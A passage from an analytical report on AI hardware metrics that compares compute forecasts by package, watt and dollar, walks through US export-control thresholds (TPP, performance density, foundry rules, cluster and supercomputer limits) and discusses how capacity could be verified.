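Suppose an operator has a 100-megawatt site and wants to know its peak computing rate after replacing all the hardware in three years. Today the site can run about 23,000 Rubin packages at the power per GPU in Supermicro's plan, with a combined BF16 peak of 92 exaFLOP/s.

| Method | Yearly factor | Factor after three years | Projected peak (exaFLOP/s) |
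|---|---|---|---|
| Per package, leading clusters | 1.60 | 4.1 | 380 |
| Per package, all AI hardware | 1.36 | 2.5 | 230 |
| Per watt, leading clusters | 1.34 | 2.4 | 220 |
| Per watt, Nvidia systems since the H100 | 1.16 | 1.6 | 140 |

The highest projection is 2.7 times the lowest. The two rows for leading clusters come from the same study but differ by a factor of 1.7, because the package method assumes that the site can power 23,000 packages of the new type. If performance grows each year by a factor of 1.60 per package but only 1.34 per watt, each package needs 19% more power every year. After three years, the same number of packages would need about 170 megawatts.

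Epoch AI's 36% trend gives nearly the same result as the per-watt trend for leading clusters, but that is no reason to prefer it. It makes the same assumption about power, and its result would be too high if packages kept drawing more power. For this site, the range of 140 to 220 exaFLOP/s seems more realistic. An operator who can use FP8 could expect more, since the 8-bit efficiency of Nvidia's systems has grown by about 41% a year.

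The choice of unit matters much less when the power supply can grow freely. In the data from Pilz and colleagues, the number of chips in leading clusters grew by a factor of 1.60 a year and the clusters' power by a factor of 1.95. Over three years, multiplying chips by performance per chip gives a 17-fold increase, and multiplying power by performance per watt gives an 18-fold increase. If power grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the per-watt method would give an eightfold increase, while a forecaster who kept extrapolating the earlier growth in chip numbers would still expect a 17-fold increase.

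So far, power growth at the largest sites does not seem to be slowing. Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which means it grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. This trend does not apply to an individual operator with a fixed grid connection.

### Counting tokens and training steps

A forecaster could use the work the hardware delivers, such as tokens or training steps per dollar or per joule, instead of its peak rate. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes one such measure, the total cost of ownership per million tokens.

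Computing power is least useful as a unit where memory or links limit the speed. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's computing power. It looks like a bad purchase in Epoch AI's price data, at a third of the H100's performance per dollar. But Pilz and colleagues note that its inference performance is comparable to the H100's on some workloads because of its high memory bandwidth.

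The latest generation shows the same problem. Ibarra and colleagues measured 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt on DeepSeek R1 from the Vera Rubin rack as from the GB200 rack. Dense peak performance per watt of design power rose only 1.9-fold in FP4 and fell by about 15% in BF16. A forecast based on either peak would have missed most of the gain in inference.

Adding memory bandwidth as a second measure helps, but it does not work for every design. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's inference chip has no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), yet moves data from its on-chip SRAM at 150 terabytes per second. Counting HBM bandwidth would put the chip's contribution at zero, while counting delivered tokens would measure it fairly.

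Epoch AI has started to combine arithmetic, memory and communication between chips in an Inference Performance Index. Epoch AI reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. If the index is roughly right, H100-equivalents understate how fast the capacity to run AI agents is growing.

However, software and workload both affect delivered work. The GB200 rack's lead over B200 servers on DeepSeek R1 ranged from nothing to more than fourfold depending on the speed per user, so the forecast could depend on which speed is chosen. SemiAnalysis warns in *About InferenceX* that fixed benchmarks soon become obsolete and that participants often submit software built for the test. It reruns its own benchmark continuously to avoid this, but an improvement in the results may then come from new software on old hardware.

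Many forecasts of AI progress multiply hardware growth by a separate figure for growth in software efficiency. If the hardware figure is in tokens per dollar, it already includes better inference software, so the forecast counts that improvement twice. A forecaster can reduce the problem by running the same software version on both hardware generations, though this puts the newer one at a disadvantage if nobody has tuned the software for it.

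Training has fewer public measurements. To estimate the size of the cluster a model needed, Pilz and colleagues assume that large runs achieve 40% of peak performance. A fixed percentage leaves out differences between systems. They cite a SemiAnalysis test in which AMD's MI300X was less useful for large-scale training than the H100, despite its higher peak. Forecasts based on delivered work also have a short history to draw on, because no current model ran on the accelerators of 2012.

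### Matching the unit to the question

| Question | Most useful unit | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is chip technology improving? | Die, or square millimetre where known | Number format and manufacturing process |
| How many accelerators can a factory supply? | Die and memory stack | Dies and stacks per package |
| How large a model fits in one fast domain? | Rack-scale system | Memory, link bandwidth and number of packages |
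| What can a site with fixed power compute? | Watt of total site power | Number format and cooling overhead |
| What can a fixed budget buy? | Dollar of total cluster cost | Whether the price includes servers and networks |
| How much total capacity does a country or company have? | H100-equivalent | Number format |
| How many users can a service support? | Tokens per dollar or joule | Model, software and speed per user |

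The package is the easiest unit to start from, since most data are per package and a forecaster can convert them into the other units. It is not among the most useful units in the middle column because it rarely limits anything by itself.

Many projects face several limits at once. The peak computing rate is then the smallest of three amounts:

peak = min(power × FLOP/s per watt, budget × FLOP/s per dollar, packages × FLOP/s per package)

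A company with 100 megawatts for computing equipment, $5 billion for hardware and no difficulty finding chips would be limited by power. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 costs about $37,000. Pilz and colleagues multiply chip prices by about 1.7 to allow for servers, networks and discounts, which raises the cost to $64,000 per package. The company could therefore buy about 78,000 packages, but at 1.67 kilowatts each, it could power only 60,000. Their combined BF16 peak would be 150 exaFLOP/s, and a fall in chip prices would not raise it. With $3 billion, the company could buy only about 47,000 packages. Cheaper chips would then add capacity, while more energy-efficient chips at the same price per FLOP/s would only lower the electricity bill.

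## Export limits set on single devices

Most of the limits in US export controls on AI hardware apply to single devices. The first limits came in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies need a licence from the bureau to ship chips above the limits to China.

### From link speed to performance density

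Under the 2022 rule, an exporter needed a licence only for a chip that reached both of two limits. Its links to other chips, excluding memory, had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 has links of 600 gigabytes per second and scores about 5,000 on the second measure, so the bureau probably based both limits on it.

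A vendor could escape this rule by lowering either figure. Nvidia's H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, had slower links than the H100 but the same 16-bit arithmetic speed, which was more than three times the limit. In a later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said it had learned that some chips not covered by the first limits could train AI models nearly as well as those that were covered.

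The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the limits in October 2023. It dropped link bandwidth, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), and kept the arithmetic measure under the name total processing performance (TPP). It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. This table lists the thresholds in entry 3A090 of the US control list, taken from Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). A chip falls under a paragraph of that entry if it meets either of the paragraph's rows in the table.

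| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density test stops a vendor from avoiding the main limit by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on a die of roughly 800 square millimetres, a density of nearly 20. Four chips with a quarter of its circuits each would have a TPP of 3,950, below the main limit. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be nearly 20 and paragraph a would cover all four.

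If a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,800 were split into ten equal chips, each would score 1,580 and escape the export limits, because the performance density limit applies only at a TPP of 1,600 or more. But a buyer would need about 1,800 of these smaller chips to match the 72 packages of a GB200 NVL72, and each would need its own memory and links, which would make this gap in the rules expensive to use.

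A vendor could also spread the arithmetic over more silicon. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 stays outside both paragraphs only if its density is below 1.6. That requires 3,000 square millimetres of die, which is three and a half times the reticle limit and about twelve times as much silicon per operation as an H100 uses. Memory stacks and interposers don't count as "applicable" die area, so adding them doesn't lower the density.

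Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing power on a die of the same size. Its TPP is therefore a little under 2,400 and its density about 2.9, which put it just outside both rows of paragraph b when the rule took effect. The thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could still give the H20 the fast memory that inference needs.

### Shorter formats and extra dies

TPP multiplies a chip's peak rate by the bit length of the operation, so halving the bit length leaves the score unchanged if the rate doubles. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a chip that reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. If a chip's score varies by format, the highest score counts. The calculation uses dense rates, so Rubin's NVFP4 figure is 35 petaFLOP/s, not 50.

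| Package | TPP at 16 bits | Highest TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 12,500 | 2.6 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 15,800 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 20,800 | 4.3 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 8.3 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 40,000 | 60,000 | 12.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 29 |

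The H200 performs 989 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The GB200's package scores 40,000 whether the calculation uses 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 bits or 10,000 trillion at 4 bits.

From the H100 to the GB200, the highest dense peak rose about fivefold but TPP rose only 2.5-fold, because going from 8 bits to 4 doubled the peak without raising TPP. New chips will therefore outgrow the limits at nearly the same rate once shorter formats stop providing gains. Adding silicon raises TPP directly. The second die accounts for a factor of 2 in Blackwell's rise, and a package with four such dies would score about 80,000 even if no die became faster.

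In Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, halving a format's bit length no longer exactly doubles the rate, because Nvidia favoured the circuits for short formats. Rubin's TPP is 3.5 times that of the GB200's package, but its 16-bit rate is only 1.6 times as high, so TPP overstates the advance for a developer who trains in 16 bits.

The 2022 text adds up the performance of all the processing units on an "integrated circuit", a term that could mean a die or a package. Later rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security make clear that the performance of the finished package counts. Its 2025 rule describes a customer who orders a die and has another company build it into "a packaged item that exceeds the performance thresholds". A vendor therefore cannot avoid the limits by dividing a chip into several dies within one package, because the TPP stays the same, and so does the density if the total die area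 is unchanged.

Adding a second identical die to a package doubles its TPP and leaves its density unchanged. The density threshold can therefore cover a small package with high performance for its size, while the TPP threshold covers a large one however its dies perform individually. Cerebras's WSE-3, a whole wafer, has a density of 5.4, which is below the 5.92 in paragraph a. The paragraph still covers it because its TPP is about 250,000, and any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is included regardless of density.

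### Transistor counts for foundries

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives several reasons why a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know what a die will become. Performance is hard to judge from a design file, and a contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the file. The foundry may also hand over the dies unpackaged.

Since 2023 the bureau had told foundries to investigate orders for products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the limits. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company put them into a product above the TPP limit.

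The January 2025 rule shifts the burden of proof to foundries and packaging companies. They must treat certain advanced logic chips as falling under paragraph a, wherever they ship them, unless they can overcome that presumption. They can do so by relying on designers or packaging companies that the bureau has approved, or on designers that meet criteria such as having headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries.

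Transistor counts also help decide whether the presumption holds. For packages without HBM, the law firm ArentFox Schiff gives limits of 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The count covers the final package. AMD's MI455X, for example, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies, an average of about 27 billion each. A typical die would be under the 2027 limit if the foundry counted it alone, but the whole package has about nine times the permitted number.

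The bureau chose these measures because a company can verify them. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and can learn the final transistor count from the packaging company. The count is a rough guide to performance. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell but 3.5 times the TPP of the GB200's package.

The rule responds to what it describes as persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC supplied Huawei with 2.9 million accelerator dies. A limit on finished devices does little to stop such supply if the foundry believes it is making something else.

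### The limits in force at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security next changed its policy with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence for China and Macau, but the bureau now reviews some applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM stacks.

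The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X is about 1% below the TPP limit, so the bureau again seems to have set a limit to fit an existing product. A GB200 package exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 40,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

The exporter has to meet further conditions:

- US customers must not have to wait longer for their orders because of the exports.
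- The total TPP sent to China and Macau may be at most 50% of the total shipped to US customers for the same product.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment, though it may test a sample of the chips.
- The buyer must have procedures to keep out military users and other prohibited parties, including those with remote access.

The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States. The bureau still presumes denial when a company ships the same chips to China from another country.

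The 50% condition prevents an obvious workaround to the technical limits. A version of the GB200's package with one die instead of two would have a TPP of about 20,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second. It would pass both limits, and two of them would match the peak performance of the two-die package, which does not pass. But if Nvidia made it only for China, it would have no US sales, so its quota would be zero. According to the bureau's summary, the policy also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

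The memory limit counts only DRAM bandwidth, so it does not cover on-chip SRAM. Groq's inference chip performs 1.2 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 9,600, and keeps its data in SRAM that delivers 150 terabytes per second. A chip like this needs a licence but would meet both technical limits for case-by-case review, even though its memory bandwidth is more than 20 times the DRAM limit.

Another rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had extended licensing worldwide and introduced country allocations. The new rule also gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption about advanced chips and adds a control on remote computing from data centres abroad. The law firm lists no major changes to the 2023 thresholds or the January 2026 policy, so both apparently remain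 in force.

| Rule | What it measures | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP-style score and link bandwidth together | replaced in 2023 |
| October 2023 | TPP, alone or with performance density | apparently unchanged |
| January 2025, foundries | manufacturing process and transistors per package | in force, tightened in November 2026 |
| January 2026, China and Macau | TPP and DRAM bandwidth, with a quota per product | apparently unchanged |

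### How the rules treat a rack

Servers and racks have their own entry in the control list, 4A090. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), paragraph a of 4A090 applies to a whole machine if any chip inside it reaches the limits in paragraph a of 3A090. A server with a single H200 therefore falls under the same paragraph as an NVL72.

Entry 4A090.a does not cover a rack if every chip in it stays below the limits, however many chips the rack contains. For example, a system of 2,000 chips with a TPP of 1,500 each would have a total TPP of 3 million, slightly more than a GB200 NVL72, and the entry still would not cover it.

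The Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, in the version of August 2026, requires applicants for AI hardware licences to state the aggregate TPP of each item they want to export, calculated by adding up the TPP of the individual chips. The totals for the accelerators alone are as follows.

| System | Calculation | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H200s | 8 × 15,800 | about 126,000 |
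| GB200 NVL72 | 72 × 40,000 | 2.9 million |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 × 140,000 | 10.1 million |

The total is the same whether an exporter counts a rack's 72 packages or their 144 dies, so Nvidia's changing names do not affect it. It is also the same whether 72 packages with the same rating share one fast domain or are split among nine separate servers. The bureau can therefore use the total to measure how much computing capacity leaves the country, but not how well the accelerators can work together.

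Applicants must also submit a purchase order, and the bureau generally limits the licence to the quantity on it. The same paragraph on aggregate TPP explains how to apply for countries with an allocation. Those instructions presumably serve no purpose now that the AI Diffusion Rule has ended, and the bureau may have revised the paragraph since August.

### The case against device limits

Developers run large models on systems of many devices, and a limit on each device does not cap how many they can combine. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of about 4.8 million, well above that of a GB200 NVL72, although each Huawei package has less than a third of the TPP of a Blackwell package.

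However, the Ascend 910C's TPP is 2.6 times the main limit, and each of its two dies would exceed that limit alone, so lower thresholds would have made no difference. The CloudMatrix shows how a company without access to the best accelerators can compensate by connecting more of the weaker ones with fast links and using more electricity, which is a problem for any policy that relies on withholding the best devices.

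The objection is more convincing for the links on American chips. Exporters using the January 2026 policy must report a chip's link bandwidth, but the policy doesn't limit it. The H200 has a link bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100 and 50% more than the 2022 limit allowed. The definition of link bandwidth excludes connections to other chips in the same package. This exclusion does little harm because adding dies to a package raises its TPP, but adding packages to a domain doesn't raise the TPP of any device.

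This omission matters more for some workloads than for others. The 72-GPU domain raised throughput on DeepSeek R1 up to about fourfold at some speeds, although its packages had nearly the same TPP as those in the eight-GPU servers. At other speeds, and in most training, the gain from a larger domain is much smaller.

The 2022 rule exempted any chip with slow links, however powerful, so restoring it would not solve the problem. A stricter version could require a licence for any chip that exceeded either the TPP limit or the bandwidth limit. This would make it harder to build large domains from chips that are otherwise free to export, and would mainly slow the serving of large mixture-of-experts models. Buyers could adapt in part by choosing models and methods that need less communication, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 without tensor parallelism. The rule would also have to deal with switches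 and optical modules, which have little or no TPP.

### The case for counting devices

Linking packages makes them more useful but does not raise their combined peak computing power, so a country's total still depends on how many dies it can make or buy. The 2.9 million dies that Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei received from TSMC have a combined dense BF16 peak of about 1.1 zettaFLOP/s at the 910C's rate per die. The four largest US cloud companies had bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages by March 2025, with a combined peak of about 4.5 zettaFLOP/s at the GB200's rate. Huawei would have needed about 11.5 million dies to match that.

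Larger systems do not ease this shortage, because Huawei needs about 3.2 times as many dies as Nvidia for the same peak performance, regardless of how many systems the dies are spread across. These figures leave out the output of Chinese factories, so they describe one source of supply, not China's total capacity.

Memory makes the shortage worse. The CloudMatrix 384 has about 49 terabytes of HBM and the GB200 rack about 14, so Huawei's system uses roughly twice as much memory per unit of computing power. The extra memory helps with long contexts, but Huawei has to obtain it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on certain types of HBM in December 2024. A device limit that also covers memory can therefore restrict how many systems are built, even without a rule on their size.

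Electricity looks like a weaker constraint. Huawei's estimated 1.05 million 910C packages would fill about 2,700 CloudMatrix systems, which would draw 1.3 gigawatts. GB200 racks with the same total peak BF16 performance would draw about 0.55 gigawatts. The difference is less than one large power station produces, and Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of electricity.

A finished package is also easier to inspect and count than a system. Its TPP does not depend on what the buyer connects it to, and a laboratory can test it before it leaves the country. A limit per rack would need a definition of a rack. Meta already divides a 72-GPU domain between two racks, Huawei spreads a single domain over 16 racks, and a buyer could connect separate servers after delivery.

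This advantage is smaller earlier in production. The bureau wrote the foundry rule because no one can reliably tell from a die or its design file what the finished package will do. Inspectors also see only the goods that pass through a checkpoint, so they miss smuggled chips and chips made in China.

TPP multiplied by the number of devices is a reasonable measure for limiting total computing power, and the 50% quota in the January 2026 rule already works this way. TPP is much less suitable for judging how well a buyer can serve a large model, because the H20's fast memory and the NVL72's fast links both improve inference without raising TPP. The January 2026 rule limits only one of these two features.

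## Thresholds set on cluster capacity

A government can also set a threshold on the combined capacity of many devices, in one data centre or across a country. The United States has written several such rules, but only the oldest still appears to be in force.

| Rule | Threshold | Boundary | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer end-use rule (2022) | 100 petaFLOP/s in FP64 or 200 in FP32 | 41,600 cubic feet | apparently in force |
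| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁰ operations per second | one data centre, links above 100 Gbit/s | revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed reporting rule (2024) | more than 10²⁰ dense operations per second | links above 300 Gbit/s | proposed under the revoked order |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 790 million TPP | one country, 2025 to 2027 | rescinded |

### Reporting large clusters

*EO 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order did not limit the size of clusters. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data centre, its network ran at more than 100 gigabits per second, and its theoretical maximum for training AI was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second. Machines linked only through other machines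 still counted as part of the same cluster.

These values applied only until the Commerce Department set its own. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have raised the link speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. It would also have excluded sparse rates and counted a multiply-add as two operations. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies then exceeded the thresholds for clusters and models. Four months later, President Trump revoked the order that the proposed rule was meant to carry out.

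### The hardware behind 10²⁰ operations per second

Neither text specified a number format, so the same threshold could mean very different amounts of hardware.

| Rate used for the count | H100 packages | GB200 NVL72 racks | Vera Rubin NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 101,000 | 556 | 347 |
| FP8, dense | 50,500 | 278 | 80 |
| FP4, dense | not supported | 139 | 40 |
| FP4, sparse | not supported | 70 | 28 |

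The words "for training AI" in the order arguably ruled out the last row, because Nvidia quotes Rubin's sparse rate for inference. BIS then explicitly excluded sparse rates. That still leaves a range of 40 to 347 Vera Rubin racks, which would draw 9 to 79 megawatts at their design power. By Epoch AI's price estimate, the GB200 packages alone would cost about $370 million at the dense FP4 rate and $1.5 billion at the BF16 rate.

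Few developers train in FP4 yet, so counting a cluster's capacity in FP4 would include capacity that most of them cannot use for training. Counting in BF16 would leave out most of Rubin's improvement, which is already useful to developers who train in 8 bits.

Multiplying operations by bit length, as the chip rules do, removes much of the ambiguity. At 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations per second correspond to a TPP of 1.6 billion. A company would reach that with 556 GB200 racks, whichever main format it used for the calculation. It would need 159 Vera Rubin racks, because TPP is based on the highest-scoring format and Rubin scores highest in short formats.

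### Supercomputers defined by volume

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded its controls on exports for supercomputers in October 2022, in the same rule that introduced the first chip limits. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaFLOP/s in FP64 or 200 in FP32 within 41,600 cubic feet, about 1,180 cubic metres. This is the volume of 400 racks of 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, which together cover 6,400 square feet of floor. The volume may include empty space between racks and parts of adjacent floors.

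An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a listed chip or computer will go into a supercomputer in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* extends the requirement to items used to install, maintain or repair such a supercomputer. BIS normally presumes that it will refuse an application, but it presumes approval for users headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. It reviews some other applications case by case, for instance when a foreign supplier offers an equivalent product that the rule does not cover.

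The rule covers several categories of less powerful chips, so it partly closes a gap in the device limits. A buyer who assembled thousands of chips that each stayed below those limits could still be building a supercomputer. But the buyer would need about 32,000 chips to reach 200 petaFLOP/s if each had a TPP of 1,500 and the H100's ratio of FP32 to 16-bit performance.

The two number formats, FP32 and FP64, suit scientific computing better than AI. About 3,000 H100s reach 200 petaFLOP/s in ordinary FP32 arithmetic, but about 400 would be enough if TF32 matrix arithmetic also counted as 32-bit. The FP64 test is just as ambiguous. Reaching 100 petaFLOP/s takes 43 Vera Rubin racks with the chips' FP64 units, but only seven if Nvidia's higher figure for FP64 matrix work also counts.

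The threshold also now permits more AI computing. The 3,000 H100s reach about 6 exaFLOP/s in FP8, while about 1,540 Rubin packages with the same total FP32 rate reach 27 exaFLOP/s. A vendor could raise that amount further by leaving FP32 and FP64 units out of an AI chip.

Volume is a poor boundary when optical links let operators spread equipment out. On the FP32 count, 22 Vera Rubin racks qualify as a supercomputer, so an operator could stay below the threshold by placing only 21 racks in every 6,400 square feet. That would leave about 28 square metres per rack. The operator would pay for a larger building and more fibre but could run the same training job.

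### Country allocations in the diffusion rule

In January 2025 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that earlier controls addressed the military use of even small numbers of chips in certain countries. The new rule was meant to control where companies could build clusters large enough to train the most advanced models.

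BIS exempted most buyers based in 18 countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, from individual licences, and kept its strict policy towards China. Most other countries received a fixed allocation, and BIS would have refused licences once a country had used it up. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, gives several limits in TPP. This table converts them into packages.

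| Purpose of the limit | TPP | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly shipments to one buyer without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 670 | 190 |
| Purchases that a buyer in an exempt country had to certify to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 | 6,300 | 1,800 |
| Allocation for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 19,800 | 5,600 |
| Allocation with assurances from its government | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | 39,500 | 11,300 |

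BIS seems to have chosen the limits with the H100 in mind, since the numbers in that chip's column are round. A country that used its allocation on Rubins instead of H100s would have had the same FP8 capacity but less than half the BF16 capacity. India and Iceland had the same allocation despite their very different sizes. Companies that accepted strict security conditions could apply for validated end user status and obtain much larger quantities.

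The allocation covered only chips in the top category of the device limits. Nvidia's H20 was outside that category, so a country could have bought any number of H20s without using any of its allocation. This gap is larger for inference than for training because the H20 has fast memory.

Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, after a new administration had taken office. AGORA lists the rule as defunct, and the rule that took effect in November 2026 formally rescinds it. The United States therefore no longer allots each country a fixed amount of AI computing capacity, but it still has a quota on chips for China and Macau.

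### What a threshold has to define

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that would count clusters in H100-equivalents. The treaty would still have to specify a number format, because a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could contain about 250 Rubins if inspectors counted in BF16 but only about 110 in FP8.

A threshold needs a clear site boundary as well as a format and a dense rate. If it covers only one building, a company can stay under it by putting half its racks in the building next door. Counting everything with the same owner may include machines on different continents that never work together. A sensible compromise would be to count all the machines on a campus, plus any others that exchange data with them above a certain speed.

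That speed has to apply to all the links between two groups of machines combined. Xu and colleagues describe current network adapters that carry 800 gigabits per second, so practically any new cluster within a building exceeds both the 100 and the 300 gigabit limits. Whether the limit covers each link or all of them combined matters more between buildings. Suppose two sites train a model with 405 billion parameters and exchange two-byte gradients after a training step. Each site has to send 810 gigabytes, which takes 65 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. A thousand such lines would cut the time to 0.065 seconds, although no single line would exceed the limit in the order.

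The last choice is how the threshold changes over time. Leading AI supercomputers have become about 2.5 times as powerful each year, according to Pilz and colleagues. To keep up, a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second set in late 2023 would have had to rise to about 1.6 × 10²¹ by late 2026. Colossus 2, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's data, can perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, 30 times the threshold in the order.

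Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. Raising it makes sense if the government wants to watch only the few companies at the frontier. If the government is worried about what anyone can do with a given amount of computing, raising the threshold defeats the purpose, and better algorithms may even justify lowering it. BIS expected to revise its threshold values as technology advanced and noted that this might limit the number of companies covered.

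A threshold in megawatts would avoid the question of number formats. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* already uses one, defining a data centre project as one that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data. Meeting the threshold can help a project get support and places no restrictions on it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) mentions loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects.

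A fixed limit of 100 megawatts would allow more AI computing capacity every year as hardware became more efficient. A 100-megawatt site can power roughly 23,000 Rubins today, which together perform 4 × 10²⁰ FP8 operations per second. If 8-bit efficiency kept growing by 41% a year, that capacity would nearly triple in three years.

### Checking a cluster

Sales records are a natural place to start when checking a buyer's capacity, because a few vendors make most accelerators and know how many they ship. But a single vendor cannot see what a buyer gets from others. In the diffusion rule, BIS therefore required buyers who used the yearly exemption to certify how much they had received and to report when they reached the limit. A validated company also had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a data centre in a new location. Records become less reliable when chips are resold, and buyers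 may use shell companies to hide their purchases, as BIS has found with its device limits.

Electricity use is harder to hide, but it gives only a rough estimate of computing capacity. A dense FP8 peak of 10²⁰ operations per second requires about 71 megawatts with H100 servers, 33 with GB200 racks and 18 with Vera Rubin racks. A site whose computing equipment draws 30 megawatts could therefore have from 0.4 to 1.7 times that capacity. Operators can also run chips below their rated power, as Meta does. Inspectors can use power data to choose which sites to visit, but not to determine whether a site exceeds a threshold.

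Inspectors on site can identify and count the hardware. Eighty Vera Rubin racks occupy less than 60 square metres, excluding aisles, so counting them would not take long. Tracing the network is more work, since fibres to another hall may be easy to miss or to add later.

Registration would make inspections faster. A government could record the serial number, owner and location of every accelerator when the vendor sells it and require an update after each move. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If a share p of the chips at a site is unregistered, the chance of finding at least one among n randomly chosen chips is approximately

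P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips were unregistered, inspectors who sampled 100 would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If 1% were unregistered, the chance would be 63%. Sampling works only at sites the inspectors know about. To find undeclared sites, they would have to compare sales with registrations and look for unexplained power use. Chips from a country that does not take part would be missing from both the sales records and the register.

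These checks are much easier within one country. BIS based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Under a treaty, rival governments would have to grant each other similar access, and they might refuse because data centres hold commercial and military secrets. Even at home, BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

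### Split, rented and inference clusters

Developers could avoid a cluster threshold by training across several sites, each below it. The 2023 order left this option open because its threshold applied only to clusters in a single data centre, a condition BIS removed in its proposal. Slow links between sites do not fully prevent such training, because developers can synchronise less often than after every step. A limit on a company's or country's total capacity would cover these arrangements, but it would also count many unrelated clusters.

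Rented capacity raises a different problem, because the company that trains the model may own no hardware. BIS's proposed wording for clusters covered those who acquire, develop or come into possession of one, which may not include a tenant. The White House had addressed part of this by directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, including customers of foreign resellers. A developer who rented from three providers could still look small to each of them. The government could detect the developer's total capacity only by combining the providers' reports and checking who the customers were. The export rule of November 2026 also adds a control on remote computing, but a requirement to report domestic rentals would need its own legal basis.

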